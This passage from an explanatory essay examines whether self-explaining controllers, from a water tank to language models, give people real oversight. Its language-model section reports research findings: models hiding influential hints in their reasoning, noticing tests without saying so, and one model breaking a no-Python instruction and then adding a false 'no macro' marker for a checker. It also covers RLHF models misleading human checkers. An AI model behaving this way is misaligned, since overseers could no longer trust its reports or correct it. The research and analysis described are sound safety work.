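The tank's program could go further and use the language model mainly to interpret questions. If the supervisor types "Where's my feed gone?", the model could translate this into a query about the valve closing at 14:02. The program would display the query so the supervisor could spot a misunderstanding, then compute the answer from the metamodel and the trace. If the model also phrases the answer, the program can check that every figure in it appears in the computed result. This check would miss a sentence that has the right figures but reverses cause and effect, such as "The pressure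 reached 6.3 bar because the valve closed." A prepared sentence with blanks for the figures is safer for safety messages.

### Language models that explain their own decisions

A language model can also be the controller. In *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026), language models set a heater and a fan and gave a reason for each setting. Some wrongly stated that the fan raises the temperature. The small model Mistral-7B reliably identified whether the temperature was too high or too low but rarely mentioned stability or what would happen next. GPT-4o justified its settings by both current and expected conditions.

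The researchers asked whether explanations were physically coherent and matched the chosen action. An explanation can meet both criteria and still have nothing to do with how the model chose the action. Researchers have developed two kinds of test for whether an explanation reflects how the model chose.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they looked at cases where the hint changed the answer and checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. They also trained models in settings where following a wrong hint earned points. The models learned to follow the hint in more than 99 percent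 of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in less than 2 percent.

The tank's owner could test a language model in the same way by adding a stray comment to its inputs, such as "the valve is usually at 40 percent by now". If the comment changes the command, the owner could check whether the explanation mentions it.

In the other kind of test, researchers plant a known state inside the model and ask the model about it. A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, recorded the pattern of activations associated with a word, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the planted concept about 20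 percent of the time when the pattern was added at the strength and place in the network that worked best. It almost never reported an injected thought when Lindsey had planted nothing. So the model had some access to its own states, but it usually failed to detect a planted concept.

Models' written reasoning has become less revealing since then. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can work out more of a problem silently needs to write down less of its reasoning.

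A model's written reasoning can influence what it does, even though it is an incomplete record. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research on models that sometimes acted covertly against instructions. When the researchers removed remarks about being tested from a model's reasoning, covert actions became more frequent, and when they added such remarks, covert actions became rarer.

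### Reading the activations instead

Researchers can examine a model's activations instead of relying on the model's own account. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for translating activations into text. One copy of the language model learns to turn an activation into a written description, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the original. Training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or readable.

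The translations revealed things that models had not written. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It refused to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons. It did not mention that the situation might be a test, but the translations included the phrase "safety evaluation context". According to The Decoder, signs that the model recognised a test appeared in more than 5 percent of cases in 10 of 16 evaluations, though in most of them its written reasoning hardly ever mentioned this.

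In a case closer to a controller with a rule, Claude Mythos Preview was instructed not to use macros or Python scripts. It used Python anyway and added a line to its code declaring that it had used no macro. Its written reasoning did not mention a possible checker, but the translated activations described the line as a marker meant for one. A metamodel that listed the instruction as one of the system's rules would have reported that the model uses no macros, and the added line would have appeared to confirm it.

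The translations are unreliable. They get the general topic right roughly 64 percent of the time, but only 24 percent of specific quotations or numbers are correct. A translation that mentioned high pressure at the tank would probably be worth checking, but a figure of 6.3 bar in it would probably be wrong. The method also requires a lot of computation and reads only one layer of the network at a time. In a benchmark where auditing programs had to find out why a model had been behaving badly, those with access to translations identified the cause in 12 percent of runs without seeing the training data. Programs that could only converse with the model, or that used an older technique for reading activations, almost never did.

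| | Asking the model | Translating its activations |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the answer | The model's own account | A second model trained to describe the activations |
| Main weakness | May leave out what changed the decision | Invents details |
| Can the model shape the answer to suit the listener? | Yes | Not directly |
| Measured result | 25% and 39% of influential hints mentioned (2025) | 64% of topics and 24% of specifics correct (2026) |

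The percentages come from different tests, so they don't show which method is more accurate overall. The two methods make different errors, though, and a disagreement between them is a useful warning.

Even a correct reading of a model's activations doesn't show what caused its answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a model answering the question "What is the color of grass?" Two internal features, patterns of activity that seem to stand for a concept, both responded to green. When the researchers suppressed one, the model's answer changed to "Red". Suppressing the other didn't change the answer, apparently because that feature concerned the codes computers use for colours. As at the tank, the researchers had to change one thing at a time to find the cause.

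A language model then predicted, from descriptions of several similar features, which one would change an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activated each feature most strongly. With information about which later features each one influences and which words it promotes, the model scored 0.355, which is better but far from reliable.

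Other methods read individual concepts from a network's middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved one of these, the Jacobian lens, largely by discarding groups of activations that gave poor readings. The new version more reliably reveals intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

According to Lindsey's December 2026 update, translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production. But the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

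### What could take the metamodel's place

For the tank's learned level controller, the supplier can store the reward, the hand-built parts and a surrogate model with its measured agreement with the controller. If the designers planned for it, the trace can also include the controller's separate estimates of cost and level. Together, these cover the goals, most of the safety rules and some individual decisions. They do not include a designer's reason for any particular valve opening, because no designer chose the openings.

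The developers of a large language model have less to put in a stored metamodel. They may write down how they intend the model to behave, but training may not have produced that behaviour. The alternative is to recover a description from the trained network. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates, from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90 percent of neurons have one main function when positive and negative activity are counted separately. The commentator thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important advance but rejects the idea that it will soon make networks fully understandable.

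Even a complete catalogue of neurons would correspond only to the list of parts in the tank's metamodel. It would lack the rules by which those parts produce a decision. The main goal of Lindsey's team used to be a full account of such mechanisms, but the team now prioritises work that could improve safety within 18 months.

No description of a language model can yet serve as its stored metamodel. Translated activations are more like sensor readings, because they give uncertain evidence about the model's state at one moment. They belong in the trace with the pressure and level readings, and a program that uses one in an explanation should report where it came from and how often such translations are wrong.

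## Whether self-explanation gives people oversight

Whether a controller's reasons come from a stored metamodel or from readings of a neural network, the hope is that they keep a person in charge. Oversight here means that people can detect that a system is going wrong and stop or correct it in time. The argument that self-explanation provides this goes as follows:

1. The explanation is true.
2. The supervisor understands it.
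3. The supervisor can tell a good reason from a bad one.
4. The supervisor has the time, authority and means to act on it.
5. Therefore the supervisor has oversight of the controller.

The first premise is true only while the sensors are accurate and the metamodel matches the controller. The second is often true, but extra information sometimes left trained operators understanding less.

The other two are weaker, and even all four together may not be enough for effective oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to influence the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to do the job well. An explanation helps only with knowledge. A supervisor who has fallen asleep or no longer cares fails other conditions, however good the explanation is.

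### Checking a machine that decides better

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic reason for doubting the third premise. Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied operators of industrial processes, observed that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working.

If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, consider more factors and apply the criteria more exactly. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge in a general way whether its decisions are acceptable. If the company chose the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, the operator's judgement is also a poor guide to which of them is right when they disagree, and Bainbridge concluded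 that the monitor has "an impossible task".

A program that compares the metamodel with the trace removes part of this difficulty, because it can check that the controller followed its rules as fast as the controller runs, but it doesn't help the supervisor judge whether the rules suited the situation. When the tank's learned level controller opens the valve to 80 percent at 22:00, the program can report the expected saving on pumping. To judge whether that estimate is sound, the supervisor would need their own forecast of tomorrow's prices and demand, and the owner bought the controller because it forecasts these better than people do.

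The Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero is an extreme case. In *Trusting Intelligent Machines*, Andras, Esterle and colleagues mention moves it made that won games but that expert players could not explain. They would make the machine responsible for producing an intelligible account, but acknowledge that this assumes its reasoning contains no step beyond human ability.

Bainbridge's argument is weaker where checking a decision is easier than making it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes 24 divisions if one tries the prime numbers in order. Checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication.

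Some control decisions are similar. Suppose the tank's controller plans a day ahead and chooses one of five valve openings for each hour. There are 5²⁴ possible plans, or about 60 quadrillion, and no supervisor could confirm that the chosen plan is the cheapest. The supervisor can confirm that the plan won't overfill the tank just by adding the expected inflow and subtracting the expected demand 24 times. The second check matters much more for oversight. The controller can make it easy by displaying the predicted level for each hour, which the supervisor can also compare with the real level during the day.

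Other decisions are harder to check. A program may have learned from thousands of pumps that a faint change in vibration means a bearing will fail within a week. It may explain, truthfully and clearly, that the vibration resembles earlier failures, but a technician who cannot hear the change can test that explanation only by dismantling the pump or waiting.

Even feasible checks take effort. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because operators still made the decisions and checking the computer added to their work. Checking also takes skill, which fades. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this knowledge. A supervisor who has never controlled the tank manually has little to compare the program's reasons with. Bainbridge suggested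 a short period of manual control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator.

### Seconds to read, seconds to act

People read roughly 240 words a minute, or four a second. The tank program's full answer about 14:02 has 62 words and takes about 15 seconds to read. The shorter message, "Pressure above 6.0 bar. Valve shut until you reset it," takes under three seconds. The supervisor then has to check the reading, decide and act.

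| Emergency | Time available | What an explanation could do |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car, 2018 | 0.2 seconds from alert to collision | Nothing, since this is too short to read one word |
| F-16 fighter in a dive, 2016 | Under 10 seconds | Nothing, since the pilot was unconscious |
| Sudden failure in a nuclear reactor | A few seconds | Help afterwards |
| The tank at 14:02 | About a minute | Guide the response to the pressure |
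| Ohio power grid, 2003 | About an hour from the first critical line failure to the cascade | Guide the response, if operators knew there was a problem |

The car in the first row killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes when it alerted its operator to take over.

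*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the dive. A student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed him three times to recover. At the third call, an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At that speed, the aircraft would have fallen more than 2,000 feet while someone read the tank's ten-word message.

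Bainbridge drew a similar boundary. If a failure develops within seconds and without warning, the response must be automatic. If designers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. People can take over when the process can wait several minutes while they work out what is happening. In between, an operator may be able to gain time with a response practised so often on a simulator that it needs little thought.

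Even with enough time, the supervisor needs the authority and the means to act. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had the reason and the time to switch off the electric trim, but then could not turn the trim wheel by hand. At the tank, the supervisor could lack authority if stopping the plant requires permission from a production manager who has gone home.

### Oversight on paper

An organisation can appoint a reviewer without providing any of this. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), drawing on Human Rights Watch and press reports, describes military officers who approved the output of AI-assisted targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds. They mainly confirmed one demographic characteristic and did not examine how the system had classified the person. Adding an explanation would not have solved the problem, because reading even the tank program's 62 words takes about fifteen seconds,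 which would leave about five to question them.

Green (2021, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*) examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found that people are mostly unable to perform the functions they assign. The policies therefore give a false sense of security and make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. Explanations may add to the problem, since Green reports evidence that even baseless ones can raise trust. He would require an agency to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and to obtain public approval, before it uses the algorithm.

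*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) divides the causes of ineffective oversight into lack of competence and bad incentives. An overseer may not understand the system, or may be short of time, bored, or have a financial reason to agree with it. Laux studied drafts of the EU AI Act and found that they required effective oversight but gave little guidance on how to achieve it. The final text still lets the supplier decide how supervisors come to understand the system.

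Incentives can also turn supervisors against the automation. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or else the operators switched the process to manual. She thought monitoring was among the worst kinds of work because it is very boring but carries a lot of responsibility. Explanations don't make it less boring, and explanations that are always right may give the supervisor even less to do.

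Most of the evidence about how people fail as overseers comes from controlled studies, often of artificial checking tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI systems in real settings. A plant owner can partly fill this gap by testing oversight at their own plant. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection they need, instead of assuming that having a reviewer is enough. At the tank, a drill with some wrong explanations, like the experiment proposed for licensed operators, would also show whether supervisors feel free to stop the plant.

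### An explainer that fails with the system

Even if all four premises hold in normal operation, the argument also assumes that the explanation will still be available when something breaks. Safety engineers usually keep a monitor separate from the equipment it monitors so that one fault cannot disable both. Self-explanation, as Leue and colleagues define it, instead combines the two into one system.

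An explainer is less likely to reveal a controller's faults if some of those faults also disable the explainer. As a rough example, suppose the controller is faulty 1 percent of the time, and the explainer fails to reveal a fault 1 percent of the time. If these failures are independent, an unrevealed fault is present 0.01 percent of the time, or one hour in 10,000. If a tenth of the controller's faults also disable the explainer, because the two share a computer, a sensor or a power supply, the figure rises to about 0.11 percent, or one hour in 900.

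The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 began with a failure of this kind. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reconstructs the afternoon. FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, ran its network through a computer system that collected readings and raised alarms. Shortly after 14:14 the alarm program stalled while processing one event, and new events piled up behind it. The system had no alarm for this failure, so the screens stopped showing new problems.

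At 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed. Its software, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Both servers paged the company's technicians, who did not tell the control room. By 15:08 the technicians had restarted the first server, and its diagnostics showed every expected process running, although the alarm program was still frozen.

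Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. FirstEnergy's operators still had mostly valid data on their screens but did not know they needed to search it. Neighbouring companies, whose own data were good, telephoned about lines that had tripped. An operator who had no matching alarm dismissed the information from one of these calls. The cascade began at about 16:06 and cut off 50 million people. The operators could have prevented it until shortly before it began. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have done so by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland.

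An explaining program on the same servers would have gone down with them. One that stalled like the alarm program would have been more dangerous, because if a program produces output only when something needs explaining, operators can't tell whether it has failed or all is well. Bainbridge had already asked in 1983 who notices when the alarm system is not working, and wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A regular "still running" signal would not be enough, because FirstEnergy's diagnostics gave the equivalent of one. It would be better to send a simulated event, marked as a test, through the whole chain every few minutes. A separate device would sound a horn if, for example, the tank's program did not return the right explanation for a simulated 6.3 bar.

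Separate equipment does not guarantee that anybody uses it. The regional coordinator, MISO, had its own computers and a program that modelled the whole grid. An analyst turned off the program's automatic schedule to fix a problem, forgot to turn it back on and went to lunch. Later the model could not reach a solution because it treated a line that had tripped as still in service. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report from the industry's reliability council, attributes the blackout to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause.

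The blackout also suggests that explanations can help. MISO received alarms about FirstEnergy's circuit breakers, but its operators had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the alarms. A program with a list of parts could have named the line.

### Explanations selected for acceptance

The argument also depends on the explainer being designed to inform, but developers often want explanations for another purpose. Andras and colleagues recommend them to establish trust in a new machine and to restore that trust after the machine behaves unexpectedly. Suppose a supplier measures success by asking supervisors to rate each answer from 1 to 5. "The sensor reads 6.3 bar, but no other instrument confirms this" averages 3.4, and "The pressure reached 6.3 bar" averages 4.3. If the supplier keeps whichever wording scores best, it will drop the warning about the sensor, even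 though nobody intended to mislead.

The tank's program uses fixed sentences, so it cannot learn this by itself. People can still push it in that direction over several versions, particularly if plant owners choose suppliers by how satisfied their operators are. The supplier also writes the metamodel and may be a defendant after an accident, so it has a reason to prefer explanations that point to the valve or the supervisor.

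A program trained on human ratings can learn to mislead people without being asked to. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained language models on human approval and had people with limited time check the answers. After training, the models were more convincing but no better at the tasks, and the checkers approved more wrong answers.

This incentive is another reason to doubt the third premise. Even if supervisors are good at spotting ordinary bad reasons, selecting explanations for approval removes the bad reasons they notice and leaves the ones they miss. Developers can reduce this pressure by using ratings only to choose between wordings of the same facts, not to choose an explanation's content. Whether supervisors make the right decision in simulated runs is a better target than their approval.

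### Where explanations earn their place

The tank's program can still be useful despite these limits. Explanations work best when people have minutes or days to consider them and other evidence to test them against.

Self-explanations are good at exposing faults that automatic control hides. Bainbridge pointed out that a controller can hide a failure by compensating for it until the failure is too large to correct. Suppose the tank develops a slow leak, and the level controller includes the term that removes a lasting error. The level display shows 2.0 m for weeks while the valve opening creeps from 50 to 70 percent. A program that compares the trace with the plant model could report that holding the usual level at the usual demand now takes much more liquid. Naming the sensor behind a reading also shows the supervisor which instrument to check.

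Self-explanation helps with diagnosis because the right repair depends on the cause, as with the sensor that Lion Air's mechanics overlooked. It helps investigators for similar reasons, and they have time to compare each explanation with the physical evidence.

At a change of shift, the new supervisor has to learn what state the plant is in. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. They built up a set of predictions and decisions, not a list of readings. A record that the interlock tripped at 14:02, that somebody reset it at 14:31 and that the valve is closing slowly would help the next supervisor start to do the same.

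In training, a simulator can trip the interlock and ask the trainee why the valve closed. The program then displays its answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise advises people who review automated recommendations to form their own judgement first, so that they can compare it with the machine's.

### What has to stand beside the explanations

A supervisor can check an explanation against an independent measurement. Bainbridge endorsed a suggestion that plants wire displays of the main quantities directly to the instruments and use software for the detail. The choice of quantity matters, because a few of FirstEnergy's charts had direct connections and worked all afternoon, but they mostly recorded the grid's frequency, from which the operators could learn little about the lines. At the tank, a mechanical pressure gauge would measure the right quantity.

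The trace needs protection too, because an investigator can't test an explanation against a record that somebody may have edited. The system can store a digital fingerprint with each row, calculated from that row and the previous fingerprint. Changing the pressure recorded at 14:02 then changes every later fingerprint. A person with full access could recalculate them all, so the system should send the latest one to an outside body every hour or so. An investigator can then check whether anyone has changed the earlier rows since it was sent, but not whether the sensor was right.

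The strongest safeguard is a simple controller that keeps the plant safe whatever the main controller does. Engineers call this run-time assurance, and the system that saved the F-16 is an example. *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* traces the approach to the Simplex framework of Lui Sha, Bruce Krogh and Danbing Seto at Carnegie Mellon University. In the version Hobbs and colleagues describe, a filter checks each command from the main controller. If the command is safe, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it alters the command or hands the plant to a backup controller.

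The filter has to act while there is still time to keep the system within its limits. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid it. A tank at 7.0 bar with the valve open is still within its 7.5 bar rating, but the pressure may exceed that before the valve closes. The interlock's limit of 6.0 bar allows for this delay.

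Engineers have to verify only the filter and its backup, which are usually much simpler than the main controller. The work doesn't grow when the main controller becomes more complex, and they don't have to repeat it after each update. An owner could replace the level loop with a neural network that nobody can explain and still have good reason to believe the tank won't burst.

Run-time assurance's guarantee holds only as far as the engineers' model of the plant is accurate, and only for the dangers they wrote down. A filter that relies on one faulty sensor can miss a danger or cause one, as MCAS did. Hobbs and colleagues present the method as extra protection, not as a substitute for making the main controller safe.

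It also takes some decisions away from people. The filter overrode a human pilot's last command in the F-16, and the tank's interlock overrides manual control. Laux notes that some aircraft makers let automation override the pilot while others let the pilot override the automation. He says the first design is harder to reconcile with a legal duty of human oversight, but thinks it could be compatible for particular steps where safety requires it. The supervisor then oversees the interlock by reviewing its trips and limit over months, rather than in the seconds when it acts.

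Finally, somebody other than the supplier should audit the metamodel. Laux distinguishes overseers who can influence a decision as it is made from those who review it afterwards and can only correct it. The supervisor is in the first group, while the auditor is in the second and has time to test explanations the supervisor had to accept. The auditor can draw explanations at random from the past year and reconstruct each event from the protected trace, maintenance records and the separate gauge. If 2 percent of the explanations are wrong, a sample of 150 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one wrong explanation. The sample should include events where the supervisor agreed with the program, since nobody else is likely to check those.

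An auditor who depends on a supplier for repeat business may avoid unwelcome findings. Laux proposes rotating auditors, but a new auditor has to learn the system, so he would combine some rotation with a minimum standard of competence.
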